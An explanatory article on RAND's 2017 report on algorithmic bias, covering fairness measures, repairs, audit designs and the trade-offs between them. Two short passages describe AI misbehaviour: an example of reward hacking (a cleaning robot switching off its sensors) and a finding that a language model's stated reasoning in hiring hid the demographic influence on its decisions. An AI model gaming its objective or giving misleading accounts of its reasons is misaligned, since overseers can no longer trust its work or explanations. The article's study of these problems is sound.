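# William Welser IV and Osonde Osoba's recommendations for mitigating algorithmic bias

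## What the 2017 report recommended

Algorithmic bias is the systematic tendency of some automated systems to treat one group of people worse than another, for instance by overestimating its members' credit risk or likelihood of committing crimes. *An Intelligence in Our Image*, by Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV, is a short report on that problem and ways to reduce it, with 26 pages of main text. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation that works on public policy, released it in April 2017. Osoba and Welser use "artificial agents" to mean both algorithms and AI systems that make or shape decisions. They wrote for officials who use such systems, especially in criminal justice, public works and welfare administration. Donations from the advisory board of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security funded the report, with some support from fees that RAND earns on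 client work. No agency commissioned it, which may explain why its advice is so general.

Osoba was an engineer at RAND and taught at its graduate school. In the article *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), he recalled trying to build an AI system as a teenager in Nigeria, hoping to create a purely logical intelligence, and wrote that the idea of AI as a cure for human bias had so far disappointed him. He later co-wrote *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, a RAND report on fairness in machine learning, with Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues.

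Welser led RAND's Engineering and Applied Sciences Department when he discussed the report with Brodie (2017) on Arizona radio, in *Algorithms May Not Lie, But They Can Have Bias*. The department had 350 research staff, and Welser had spent eight years as a US Air Force officer before his decade at RAND, according to *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight* (2018), the consulting firm ReD Associates' announcement that he was joining as a partner in March 2018. He has run Lotic.ai, a company he co-founded, since May 2020, according to his career profile on The Org.

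Welser and Osoba signed the whole report jointly. An interview with Herold (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers Say*, is one of the few places where their emphases differ. Osoba wanted developers to be more open about their algorithms and then to test the results for unequal effects. Welser thought it was too early to require such tests in all cases.

### Why automated decisions go wrong

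Osoba and Welser began by noting that many people think software is more objective than it is and so check its output too little, a habit that psychologists and engineers call automation bias. A program applies the same procedure to everybody, but a bad procedure may harm some groups far more than others.

Checking the code is not enough to show that a learning system will behave well. A program that calculates a tip is correct if it multiplies and adds correctly, but a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to the data it receives, so it can behave badly even if its programmers make no mistakes. The report's example was Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The company tested it extensively in controlled conditions and found nothing wrong, then released it on Twitter, where users fed it material that led it to produce offensive statements.

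Osoba and Welser call this dependence a "data diet". Much of the data that organisations use for training comes from human behaviour and reflects human prejudice. In his 2018 article, Osoba gave the example of a hospital that wants software to pick the best applicants for nursing jobs. If the hospital trains the software on profiles of its excellent nurses, most of whom have been women, the software will tend to rate female candidates higher, even if nobody intends it to.

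Past decisions can also distort the data that an organisation collects next, as Osoba and Welser showed with a small simulation of policing. It had two groups with the same crime rate and a police force too small to respond to every crime. The share of crimes that the force detected in each group depended on how closely it watched that group. After each round, a program shifted police attention towards whichever group had more recorded enforcement. Closer watching produced more recorded offences, which then justified closer watching. Over 20 rounds, the two groups' enforcement rates drew further and further apart, although their underlying crime rates were identical. Worse, each round added seemingly objective data that supported the next.

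The model's makers chose its learning rule, so it is not evidence of how often real police forces fall into the loop, but it does show that a sensible-looking rule is enough to start one. Osoba and Welser pointed out that the same rule would work well for finding oil, where concentrating on places that have yielded oil before harms nobody. In policing, the rule is objectionable because it can violate the social principle that enforcement should be proportional to crime, which the program doesn't include unless somebody adds it.

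Small samples cause a different kind of error, because statistical methods such as machine learning are less reliable where there is less data. For a simple average, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an estimate for a group with a hundredth of the records has about ten times the error. A credit-scoring system will therefore tend to make more mistakes about people whose communities have rarely had access to credit. Osoba later cited research on commercial facial-recognition systems with error rates below 1 per cent for light-skinned men and almost 35 per cent for dark-skinned women. He partly blamed training photographs that were mainly of white men, but added that better data alone would not make algorithms fair.

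Osoba and Welser argued that an algorithm can be biased even if race, sex and other sensitive fields are deleted before training. They had heard system designers claim the opposite, and they followed the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst in rejecting that claim. The remaining data can contain proxies, which are permitted variables from which someone can infer a hidden one. A ZIP code, the American postal code, reveals a lot about income and, where neighbourhoods are segregated, about race. Each additional data set makes such inferences stronger. A learning algorithm that uses ZIP codes for prediction can therefore reproduce much of the effect of the deleted field. Proxies also make it harder to legislate against bias, because lawmakers can ban the explicit use of race in lending or hiring much more easily than they can ban a probabilistic inference about it.

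More data would not solve the last problem Osoba and Welser diagnosed, which is that many social questions have no agreed right answer against which to check a system. Their small example was swearing. After IBM's engineers gave their question-answering system Watson the contents of the online Urban Dictionary, it began to swear in its answers, and the engineers had to correct it. Swearing is acceptable in some situations and not in others, so the engineers could not simply look up the correct behaviour. "Treat people fairly" is an even vaguer norm. Osoba and Welser observed that courts have spent centuries dealing with vague norms and conflicting evidence, and they took their report's central concept from the law.

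### Disparate impact, with a worked example

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage, whatever the intent behind it. A protected group is one defined by a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that had screened workers with tests and requirements unrelated to the job. The tests didn't mention race but worked against black workers. The doctrine suits software well because it doesn't require proof of intent, which a program doesn't have.

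Osoba and Welser gave no formula. The usual first measure in the United States is the impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose an employer's screening program passes 50 per cent of the applicants in group A and 30 per cent of those in group B. Then

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, the program would have to pass 40 per cent of group B's applicants. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the test is job-related and that the business needs it.

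The federal framework for such assessments is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in place since 1978, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, intends to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. In its agenda, the commission projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Anyone could still compute the ratio without the guidelines, since it only requires arithmetic.

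Osoba and Welser passed over a conflict between two of their measures of fairness. In the policing example, they called enforcement fair if it is proportional to actual crime. The impact ratio, however, ignores the base rate, which is how often the relevant trait occurs in each group. If half of group A and 30 per cent of group B hold a licence that the job requires, a program that passes exactly the licence-holders meets the proportional standard but has an impact ratio of 0.6. The same decisions can therefore be fair by one measure and unfair by the other, and the report gives organisations little help in choosing between them.

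### The remedies in Chapter Three

Osoba and Welser sorted their remedies under four headings and expected that any solution would combine technical and non-technical ones.

"Statistical and Algorithmic Approaches" covers mathematical methods, most of them only a few years old at the time, for testing whether a system treats groups unequally and for altering its data or results if it does. Osoba and Welser noted the drawback that such schemes "will often trade some predictive power for fairness". Corrections often blur or hide information that helped the system predict. The public-sector news site Route Fifty highlighted the same sentence in *Looking for AI without the bias* (2017).

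Under "Causal Reasoning Algorithms," Osoba and Welser expressed a longer-term hope for software that could identify which factors caused a decision, whereas present systems mostly detect which factors tend to occur together. They considered accurate causal explanations the most reliable audit trail an algorithm could have. They illustrated the distinction with *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case in which a central issue was whether a statistical pattern across many sentences could show the cause of one sentence.

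"Algorithmic Literacy and Transparency" concerns the public. Osoba and Welser used "literacy" to mean knowing that algorithms can produce unfair results. They did not expect people to learn how the algorithms work, and thought some informed scepticism might be enough to weaken automation bias. They doubted that every algorithm could feasibly be made easy to understand, so for transparency they asked for disclosure, meaning that people are told when an artificial agent has had a part in a decision.

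"Personnel Approaches" is the shortest of the four. Algorithm designers are often engineers and scientists with little exposure to social policy, and as a group they are less diverse than the population their products affect. Osoba and Welser suggested only that more diverse teams could be more alert to disparate impact.

Welser and Osoba end the same passage by saying that the effort against bias should be tempered with "a healthy dose of regulatory restraint". They argue that every remedy forces an algorithm to conform to somebody's values, and that society has not settled whose values should prevail.

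The recommendations do not fully address some of the problems the report identifies. In Chapter Three, Osoba and Welser described reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot scored on how little dirt it sees can do well by shutting off its visual sensors. None of the four headings in their recommendations deals with this directly. They also cited the legal scholar Danielle Citron's concern that automated decisions may leave citizens with few ways to seek redress, but they did not recommend a right to have a human reconsider a decision. Osoba called for that right in 2018, along with human oversight of sensitive decisions.

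### Avoid algorithms, open them or audit them

In their conclusion, Osoba and Welser asked how a society might respond to unregulated artificial agents in general. It could avoid algorithms altogether, but they thought this was probably impossible because people have few other ways to make sense of the volume of data they now produce. It could instead insist on opening algorithms to inspection, but this would require a better-educated public. With deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple connected processing units, even an expert who examines the procedure may find it too complex to yield any useful insight.

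They preferred to audit what algorithms produce, an approach they took from the communication scholar Christian Sandvig and his colleagues. An output audit judges a system by its decisions, without examining its code. The calculation above is a small output audit, since it required only the program's decisions and each applicant's group. Osoba and Welser compared this approach with the way people usually judge one another, by their actions and the results. They considered output audits the most sensible option for policymakers and added that regulating algorithms by their outputs is much easier.

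That last remark is in tension with the plea for restraint a page or so earlier, and Osoba and Welser did not reconcile the two. They can be read as saying that regulators should wait, and should look at results when they do act, but they do not state this in the report.

The 2017 report's recommendations are a survey of approaches with a preference among them. Kummer (2017), in *The Risks of Bias and Errors in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice posted in the week of publication, described the report as ending with "a survey of approaches". The introduction promises recommendations, but there is no numbered list of demands. Osoba and Welser proposed no specific law, named no body to carry out the audits, and set no size at which a system should face one. When Welser talked to Herold about software for schools, he raised the matter of size as a question for the industry to answer: "Is it when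 300 children use your product? Or 100,000 children?"

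## Testing a model for unfair results and correcting it

Osoba and Welser devoted one paragraph of their recommendations to mathematical methods for fairness and did not explain how any of them work. The method closest to their concern with disparate impact is in Feldman, Friedler and colleagues' *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which gives a test for whether a data set could produce disparate impact and a way to alter the data set so that it can't.

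### Testing and repairing the data

The test uses only the data that an employer's program uses, so it doesn't require access to the program itself. A tester tries to predict each person's protected attribute from those data. If even a good predictor does little better than guessing, no program that relies on those data can treat the two groups very differently.

Feldman and colleagues used the four-fifths rule to put a number on "little better than guessing". They measured predictions by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups and equals 0.5 for pure guessing. Suppose an employer selects a share $s_A$ of group A and a smaller share $s_B$ of group B. Somebody who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone selected belongs to A and everyone rejected belongs to B. That guess is wrong for $s_B$ of group B and for $1-s_A$ of group A, so

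$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{s_B + (1 - s_A)}{2}$$

When the impact ratio is exactly 0.8, $s_A$ is $1.25\,s_B$ and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2} - s_B/8$. If a program has a lower ratio, its results can be used to predict people's groups with an error below that threshold. So if the best possible predictor can't get below the threshold, no such program exists. The screening program in the earlier example, which passed 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, has a balanced error of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.4625, so its data would fail the test.

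The test is weak when few people are selected. If an employer hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other, the impact ratio is 0.5, but the balanced error is 0.495. A tester would need a great deal of data to distinguish that from the error of 0.5 expected from guessing.

To repair the data, Feldman and colleagues rank people within their own group on each numerical variable. They then replace the scores at each rank with the median across groups, which for two groups is the midpoint. Say three applicants from group A score 60, 70 and 80, and three from group B score 40, 50 and 60. The lowest scores, 60 and 40, both become 50. The others change in the same way, so each group now has scores of 50, 60 and 70. A cut-off of 60, which used to pass all three applicants from A and one from B, now passes two from each. The order within each group has not changed, so the employer still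 gets the strongest candidates from each.

The correction puts some applicants at a disadvantage, though. The applicant from A who scored 60 now fails, while the applicant from B who scored 50 passes. The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the gap between the groups, but the correction is reasonable if the gap comes from a bad test and much harder to defend if it reflects a real difference in ability to do the job.

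Correcting unfair results also raises a legal difficulty. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city had discriminated by race when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial effects. Feldman and colleagues called this a "circularity" that any repair of disparate impact has to address, but they did not resolve it.

### Treating similar people similarly

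Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from individuals instead of groups. They required that two people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the program assigns to person $x$, then

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

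For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the program invites one with probability 0.7, it must invite the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Giving everyone the same chance would also satisfy the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful program that satisfies it.

The results then depend on who supplies $d$. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose one, or a civil-rights organisation might propose one, which the public could then debate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a company choosing among three job applicants. One has a bachelor's degree and a year's experience, and another has a master's degree and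 the same experience. Someone must decide whether the first is closer to the second than to the third, and by how much. With a thousand applicants, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. Even writing down a suitable measure could be completely infeasible for very large populations, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018). Osoba and Welser recommended the approach without mentioning any of these difficulties.

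Whether the repair above is fair also depends on the measure of similarity. Two of the six applicants, one in each group, scored 60, and the repair moved one to 50 and the other to 70. If similarity means having the same raw score, the repair breaks the condition because it treats the two differently. If it means having the same rank within one's group, the repair satisfies the condition.

In *Wrong side of the tracks*, DeDeo (2014) corrected a model's outputs instead of its inputs. The method reweighted the model's predictions to make them statistically independent of protected attributes while losing as little information as possible. DeDeo considered this at best a near-term solution until causal models were available.

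### The cost in accuracy

The loss of predictive power that Osoba and Welser warned about varies widely. Feldman and colleagues tried their full repair on a data set of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Their measure of usefulness, one minus the balanced error rate, fell only from about 74 to 72 per cent. On 1,000 German credit records, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, so the repaired data were no better than chance for telling good borrowers from bad. An organisation can limit the loss by moving scores only part of the way to the midpoint, but this also leaves part of the gap.

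These figures measure accuracy by agreement with the recorded outcomes, which past discrimination may have shaped, for example in records of promotions or salaries. If it did, as Feldman and colleagues noted, some accuracy is lost because the corrected model reproduces less of that discrimination, so a fall in measured accuracy is not always a real loss.

### The conflict that Osoba and Welser left out

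The clash between proportional treatment and the impact ratio is not peculiar to those two measures. Seven months before the RAND report came out, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a more general conflict, which Osoba and Welser did not mention. They considered systems that give each person a probability of some outcome, such as a future arrest, and set three conditions:

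- **Calibration:** among people with a score of, say, 0.6, about 60 per cent have the outcome, in each group.
- **Balance for people without the outcome:** their average score is the same in each group.
- **Balance for people with the outcome:** their average score is also the same in each group.

No scoring system can meet all three unless the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it, and suppose that both averages are equal across groups. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. For a group with base rate $p$, this gives

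$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p \quad\text{and so}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Two groups with different values of $p$ can share the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, meaning that prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

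In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the corresponding conflict for systems that only flag people as high risk. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the system is equally reliable in both, with 60 per cent of its flags correct and 40 per cent of true cases missed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 30 |
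| Of these, flagged | 30 | 18 |
| All flags | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 12 |
| People without the outcome | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Among people who will never have the outcome, the system is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping 60 per cent of the flags correct, but the system would then miss about 74 per cent of the true cases in group A.

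A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Osoba and Welser quoted ProPublica's finding that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classed as a higher risk of violent reoffending, and treated it as a demonstration of systematic bias. COMPAS's defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for black and white defendants. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, ProPublica's criticism concerned the two balance conditions and the reply concerned calibration. Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers. Recorded reoffending was more common among black defendants in the data, so no imperfect score could have met all three conditions.

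That doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The outcome recorded in such data is usually a new arrest. If the police watch one group more closely, as in Osoba and Welser's policing simulation, that group's recorded base rate is too high. A score can then be well calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime the group commits.

### RAND's second attempt

Writing for the US Department of Defense in 2023, Cabreros and colleagues, including Osoba, said that enforcing fairness typically reduces accuracy and that an algorithm usually can't meet several definitions of fairness exactly at once. The department was not yet using machine learning in personnel decisions but was paying for research on it.

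The department had three broad aims for its personnel decisions, and Cabreros and colleagues matched each to a definition. Blindness to race and sex meant deleting those fields from the data. Reward for merit meant that the system was equally likely, in every group, to identify the people who really were promoted. Representation of the country meant that the system predicted promotion at the same rate for every group. An algorithm generally can't meet all three definitions at once, so the department has to rank its aims. Cabreros and colleagues recommended that it state them precisely enough for a developer to express them mathematically, which is much more specific advice than Osoba and Welser gave in 2017.

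They also favored equal false positive rates for COMPAS. Under a decision tree they adapted from Aequitas, an earlier fairness toolkit, this is the right standard when a system's decisions are punitive, since the worst mistake is to punish someone who would have done nothing wrong. They offered this as a rule of thumb and warned that historical arrest data are arguably a poor standard for judging whether predictions were correct.

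Their software, the RAND Algorithmic Equity Tool, lets a developer apply corrections before or after training and compare the effects on fairness and accuracy. They demonstrated it with a model that favoured one racial group when trained on simulated promotion data. Deleting race from the data left the gap in place and reduced accuracy more than the other input changes they tried. Transforming the other variables to remove their individual correlations with race equalised predicted promotions with a small loss of accuracy, but the model then missed deserving candidates from the advantaged group more often than those from the disadvantaged one. Several corrections that set a different pass mark for each race narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but another widened them.

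Cabreros and colleagues cautioned that results on real data will often be less favorable. They acknowledged that separate pass marks also look like explicit discrimination. Equal promotion rates amount to a racial quota, which the law often forbids. A developer can use the tool to see a correction's trade-offs, but still needs a lawyer to say whether the correction is legal.

### Causal reasoning and *McCleskey v. Kemp*

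Osoba and Welser based much of their argument for causal reasoning on *McCleskey v. Kemp*. A Georgia jury had convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer and sentenced him to death. His lawyers relied on a study of Georgia sentencing by the legal scholar David Baldus and his colleagues, which examined about 230 variables. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 1987.

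Osoba and Welser summarised the study as finding that race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases. They did not say whose race, and most readers will assume the defendant's. According to the court's opinion, the figure refers to the victim's race. After the study adjusted for 39 non-racial variables, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black people. Black defendants were 1.1 times as likely to receive one as other defendants. An analyst who compared outcomes by the defendant's race alone, as most fairness tests would, could have missed nearly all of the disparity.

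The case is also an awkward argument for causal software. The court assumed that the study was statistically valid, but required McCleskey to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Osoba and Welser described what was missing both as proof of deliberate bias and as proof that race caused this particular sentence. These are different, because a perfect causal analysis might have shown that the victim's race changed the result without showing that anybody intended it to.

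In 2017 Matt Kusner and his colleagues gave the causal idea a precise form called counterfactual fairness. A decision about a person is fair by this definition if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Changing the entry in the race field isn't enough to test this, because a person of another race might also have had a different school, address or test score. The developer has to draw a diagram of what causes what, estimate the characteristics that the protected attribute did not influence, and base the prediction on those. In their law-school example, Kusner and his colleagues inferred a student's underlying knowledge from grades and test scores that race and sex had partly shaped. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the student had belonged to another group, so people who disagree about the diagram will disagree about whether the decision was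 fair.

Hamed Nilforoshan and his colleagues raised a more damaging objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They imagined admissions officers who all want well-prepared students but value diversity to different degrees. The best policies for these officers set a separate admission threshold for each group, much like the separate pass marks in RAND's tool. Policies that satisfy the usual causal definitions of fairness almost never do this, so for nearly every such policy there is an alternative that all the officers would prefer. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

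This is a strong argument against making causal fairness a rule for decisions, at least for people who judge an admissions policy by whom it admits. People who object to unequal treatment in itself need not judge a policy that way. The argument also has little bearing on the use that mattered most to Osoba and Welser, finding out afterwards why a system decided as it did. Software has an advantage over juries here because an analyst can run a program again with one detail changed, whereas nobody could retry McCleskey with a black victim.

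### An experiment with language models in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which some recruitment firms use to screen candidates. They gave the models real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate, so any consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name. They also instructed the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings.

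In a simple test, these instructions appeared to work, and the gap in interview rates between black and white candidates was under 2 percentage points in four models with publicly available weights. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates.

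Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. It persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, so this language was not the explanation. An employer who checked only for harm to minorities would have missed the bias. An employer using the four-fifths rule might miss it too, since interview rates of 61 and 50 per cent differ by 11 points but give an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

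The models' written reasoning did not help find the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications, with no mention of race or sex. This weakens the case for using a system's own explanation as the causal audit trail that Osoba and Welser wanted, and changing the name and comparing the decisions worked much better.

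Karvonen and Marks then corrected the models from the inside. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference as a direction that encodes race or sex. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

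Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction and $b$ is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, every activation ends up at 2 along it, and later layers can no longer use that difference. This resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair, but it changes the model's internal representation of a candidate instead of the candidate's data.

The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically black college, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts. The four corrected models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

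The experiment covered only black and white, male and female candidates, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the sizes of the gaps describe 2025 systems. The correction requires access to a model's internal activations, so Karvonen and Marks applied it only to the four open models. An employer using a closed commercial model can repeat the name test but would have to ask the supplier to make the correction.

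## Auditing decisions and deciding what the law should require

Osoba and Welser preferred output audits, such as the one Karvonen and Marks carried out when they changed the name on a résumé and compared the model's decisions. Output audits make rules easier to write, because lawmakers can describe an unacceptable result without knowing how any particular program works.

Osoba and Welser's comparison between auditing programs and judging people is imperfect. American courts often consider why someone acted as well as what happened, and in *McCleskey* a large statistical disparity was not enough without proof of discriminatory purpose, which an output audit can't supply. But an auditor can test a program on thousands of invented cases, which no manager or judge would tolerate. Cabreros and colleagues saw the ability to audit and constrain a model as a considerable strength, and did not think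 the Department of Defense would do better to leave personnel decisions entirely to people.

### Five audit designs

Osoba and Welser took the idea from Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, who had adapted it from housing research. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar tests for internet platforms and described five designs, which need different kinds of access.

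| Design | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Examines the program itself | The owner's consent, or a law that compels disclosure |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what the system showed them, or collects copies | Users who agree to take part |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and records the results | A public website or data interface |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as different users | False accounts that the platform accepts |
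| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits people to use the system and report back | Many testers, and a platform open to the public |

Code audits have a precedent in the airline industry. American Airlines owned SABRE, a booking system that listed flights from many airlines, and arranged its rankings so that American's flights often came first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to reveal their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anybody who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Disclosure could help spammers, and code alone may reveal little because its behaviour depends on the data it receives. The discussion site Reddit had published its ranking code, except for the part that protects it from spam, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about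 what some of that code did.

Asking users doesn't interfere with the platform, but the auditor can't assign people to groups at random, so if poorer users see worse results, there could be many explanations. Scraping has the same weakness. Sock puppets avoid it because two false accounts can be identical except for race or income. The auditor can also give these accounts characteristics that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status.

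In 2014, however, a researcher who used sock puppets or scraping risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Sandvig and colleagues therefore thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, because a real person who runs a few searches for a fee is unlikely to break that law. The risk has since fallen. In a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal court ruled in 2020 that merely violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

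Most algorithm audits study online platforms, as Urman and colleagues (2024) observed when they revisited Sandvig's proposals. The review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) found that such audits had exposed distortion by search engines and discrimination in advertising. But it also found that code audits and discrimination against people with intersecting identities, such as black women, needed more attention.

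Osoba and Welser were writing for officials in criminal justice and welfare, where outsiders have much less access. An auditor cannot pose as a defendant to get a risk score. ProPublica could analyse COMPAS because it obtained the scores from Broward County through a public-records request. A private employer has no similar duty to hand over its decisions, though a regulator might be able to demand them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has described six audit methods for regulators to use in inspections. They closely match Sandvig's five, with a separate category for audits through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another.

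### How pooled figures can hide a disparity

An auditor who has every decision can still get a misleading answer by adding them up the wrong way. Suppose an employer fills two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

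Each job falls well below the four-fifths threshold, but the combined figures show perfect equality.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had concealed disparities in real hiring. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. Applicants play online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Positions averaged about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone the model doesn't recommend.

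Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. In a separate study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

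Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They required a ratio below 0.8 and also a gap too large to put down to chance, which they measured with

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the groups had equal chances, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time. In Job 1, $z$ is 2.9. With the same selection rates but only 30 applicants from each group, $z$ would be 1.6, and the auditor could not rule out chance. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction to keep the expected share of false alarms among the positions they flagged to 5 per cent.

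Even after this correction, about 11 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data put black applicants at a marked disadvantage. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from black people. About 5 per cent of positions disadvantaged Asian applicants, and these received 15 per cent of applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

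Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains pooling with an imaginary tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the patterns cancel out. Such cancellation probably explains little of the actual result, because only about 0.5 per cent of positions put white applicants at a marked disadvantage. The many positions with small gaps probably diluted the ones with large gaps instead. Pooling can therefore hide discrimination even if no job favours the disadvantaged group.

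These results don't establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. About 60 per cent of applicants had not reported their race. Tools that screen résumés may also behave differently from the games in this study.

Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent also failed to get a recommendation for any of them. If each position had independently rejected half its applicants, somewhat more than the average here, the figure would have been about 0.1 per cent. These applicants need not share a race or sex, so an impact ratio can't reveal them, and each employer sees only its own rejection. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations,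 so the models didn't rate any of them unsuited to every job.

This evidence, which none of Sandvig's outside tests would easily have produced, depended on pymetrics agreeing to share its records and giving up any right to edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues worried that their findings might discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggested that legislators consider a legal right of access for researchers, which the EU already grants for very large online platforms.

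### When the records reflect past decisions

Some audits compare decisions with recorded outcomes, and those records may be biased, as in Osoba and Welser's policing simulation. An auditor checking whether enforcement is proportional to crime can't observe all crime, and may be tempted to use recorded crime instead.

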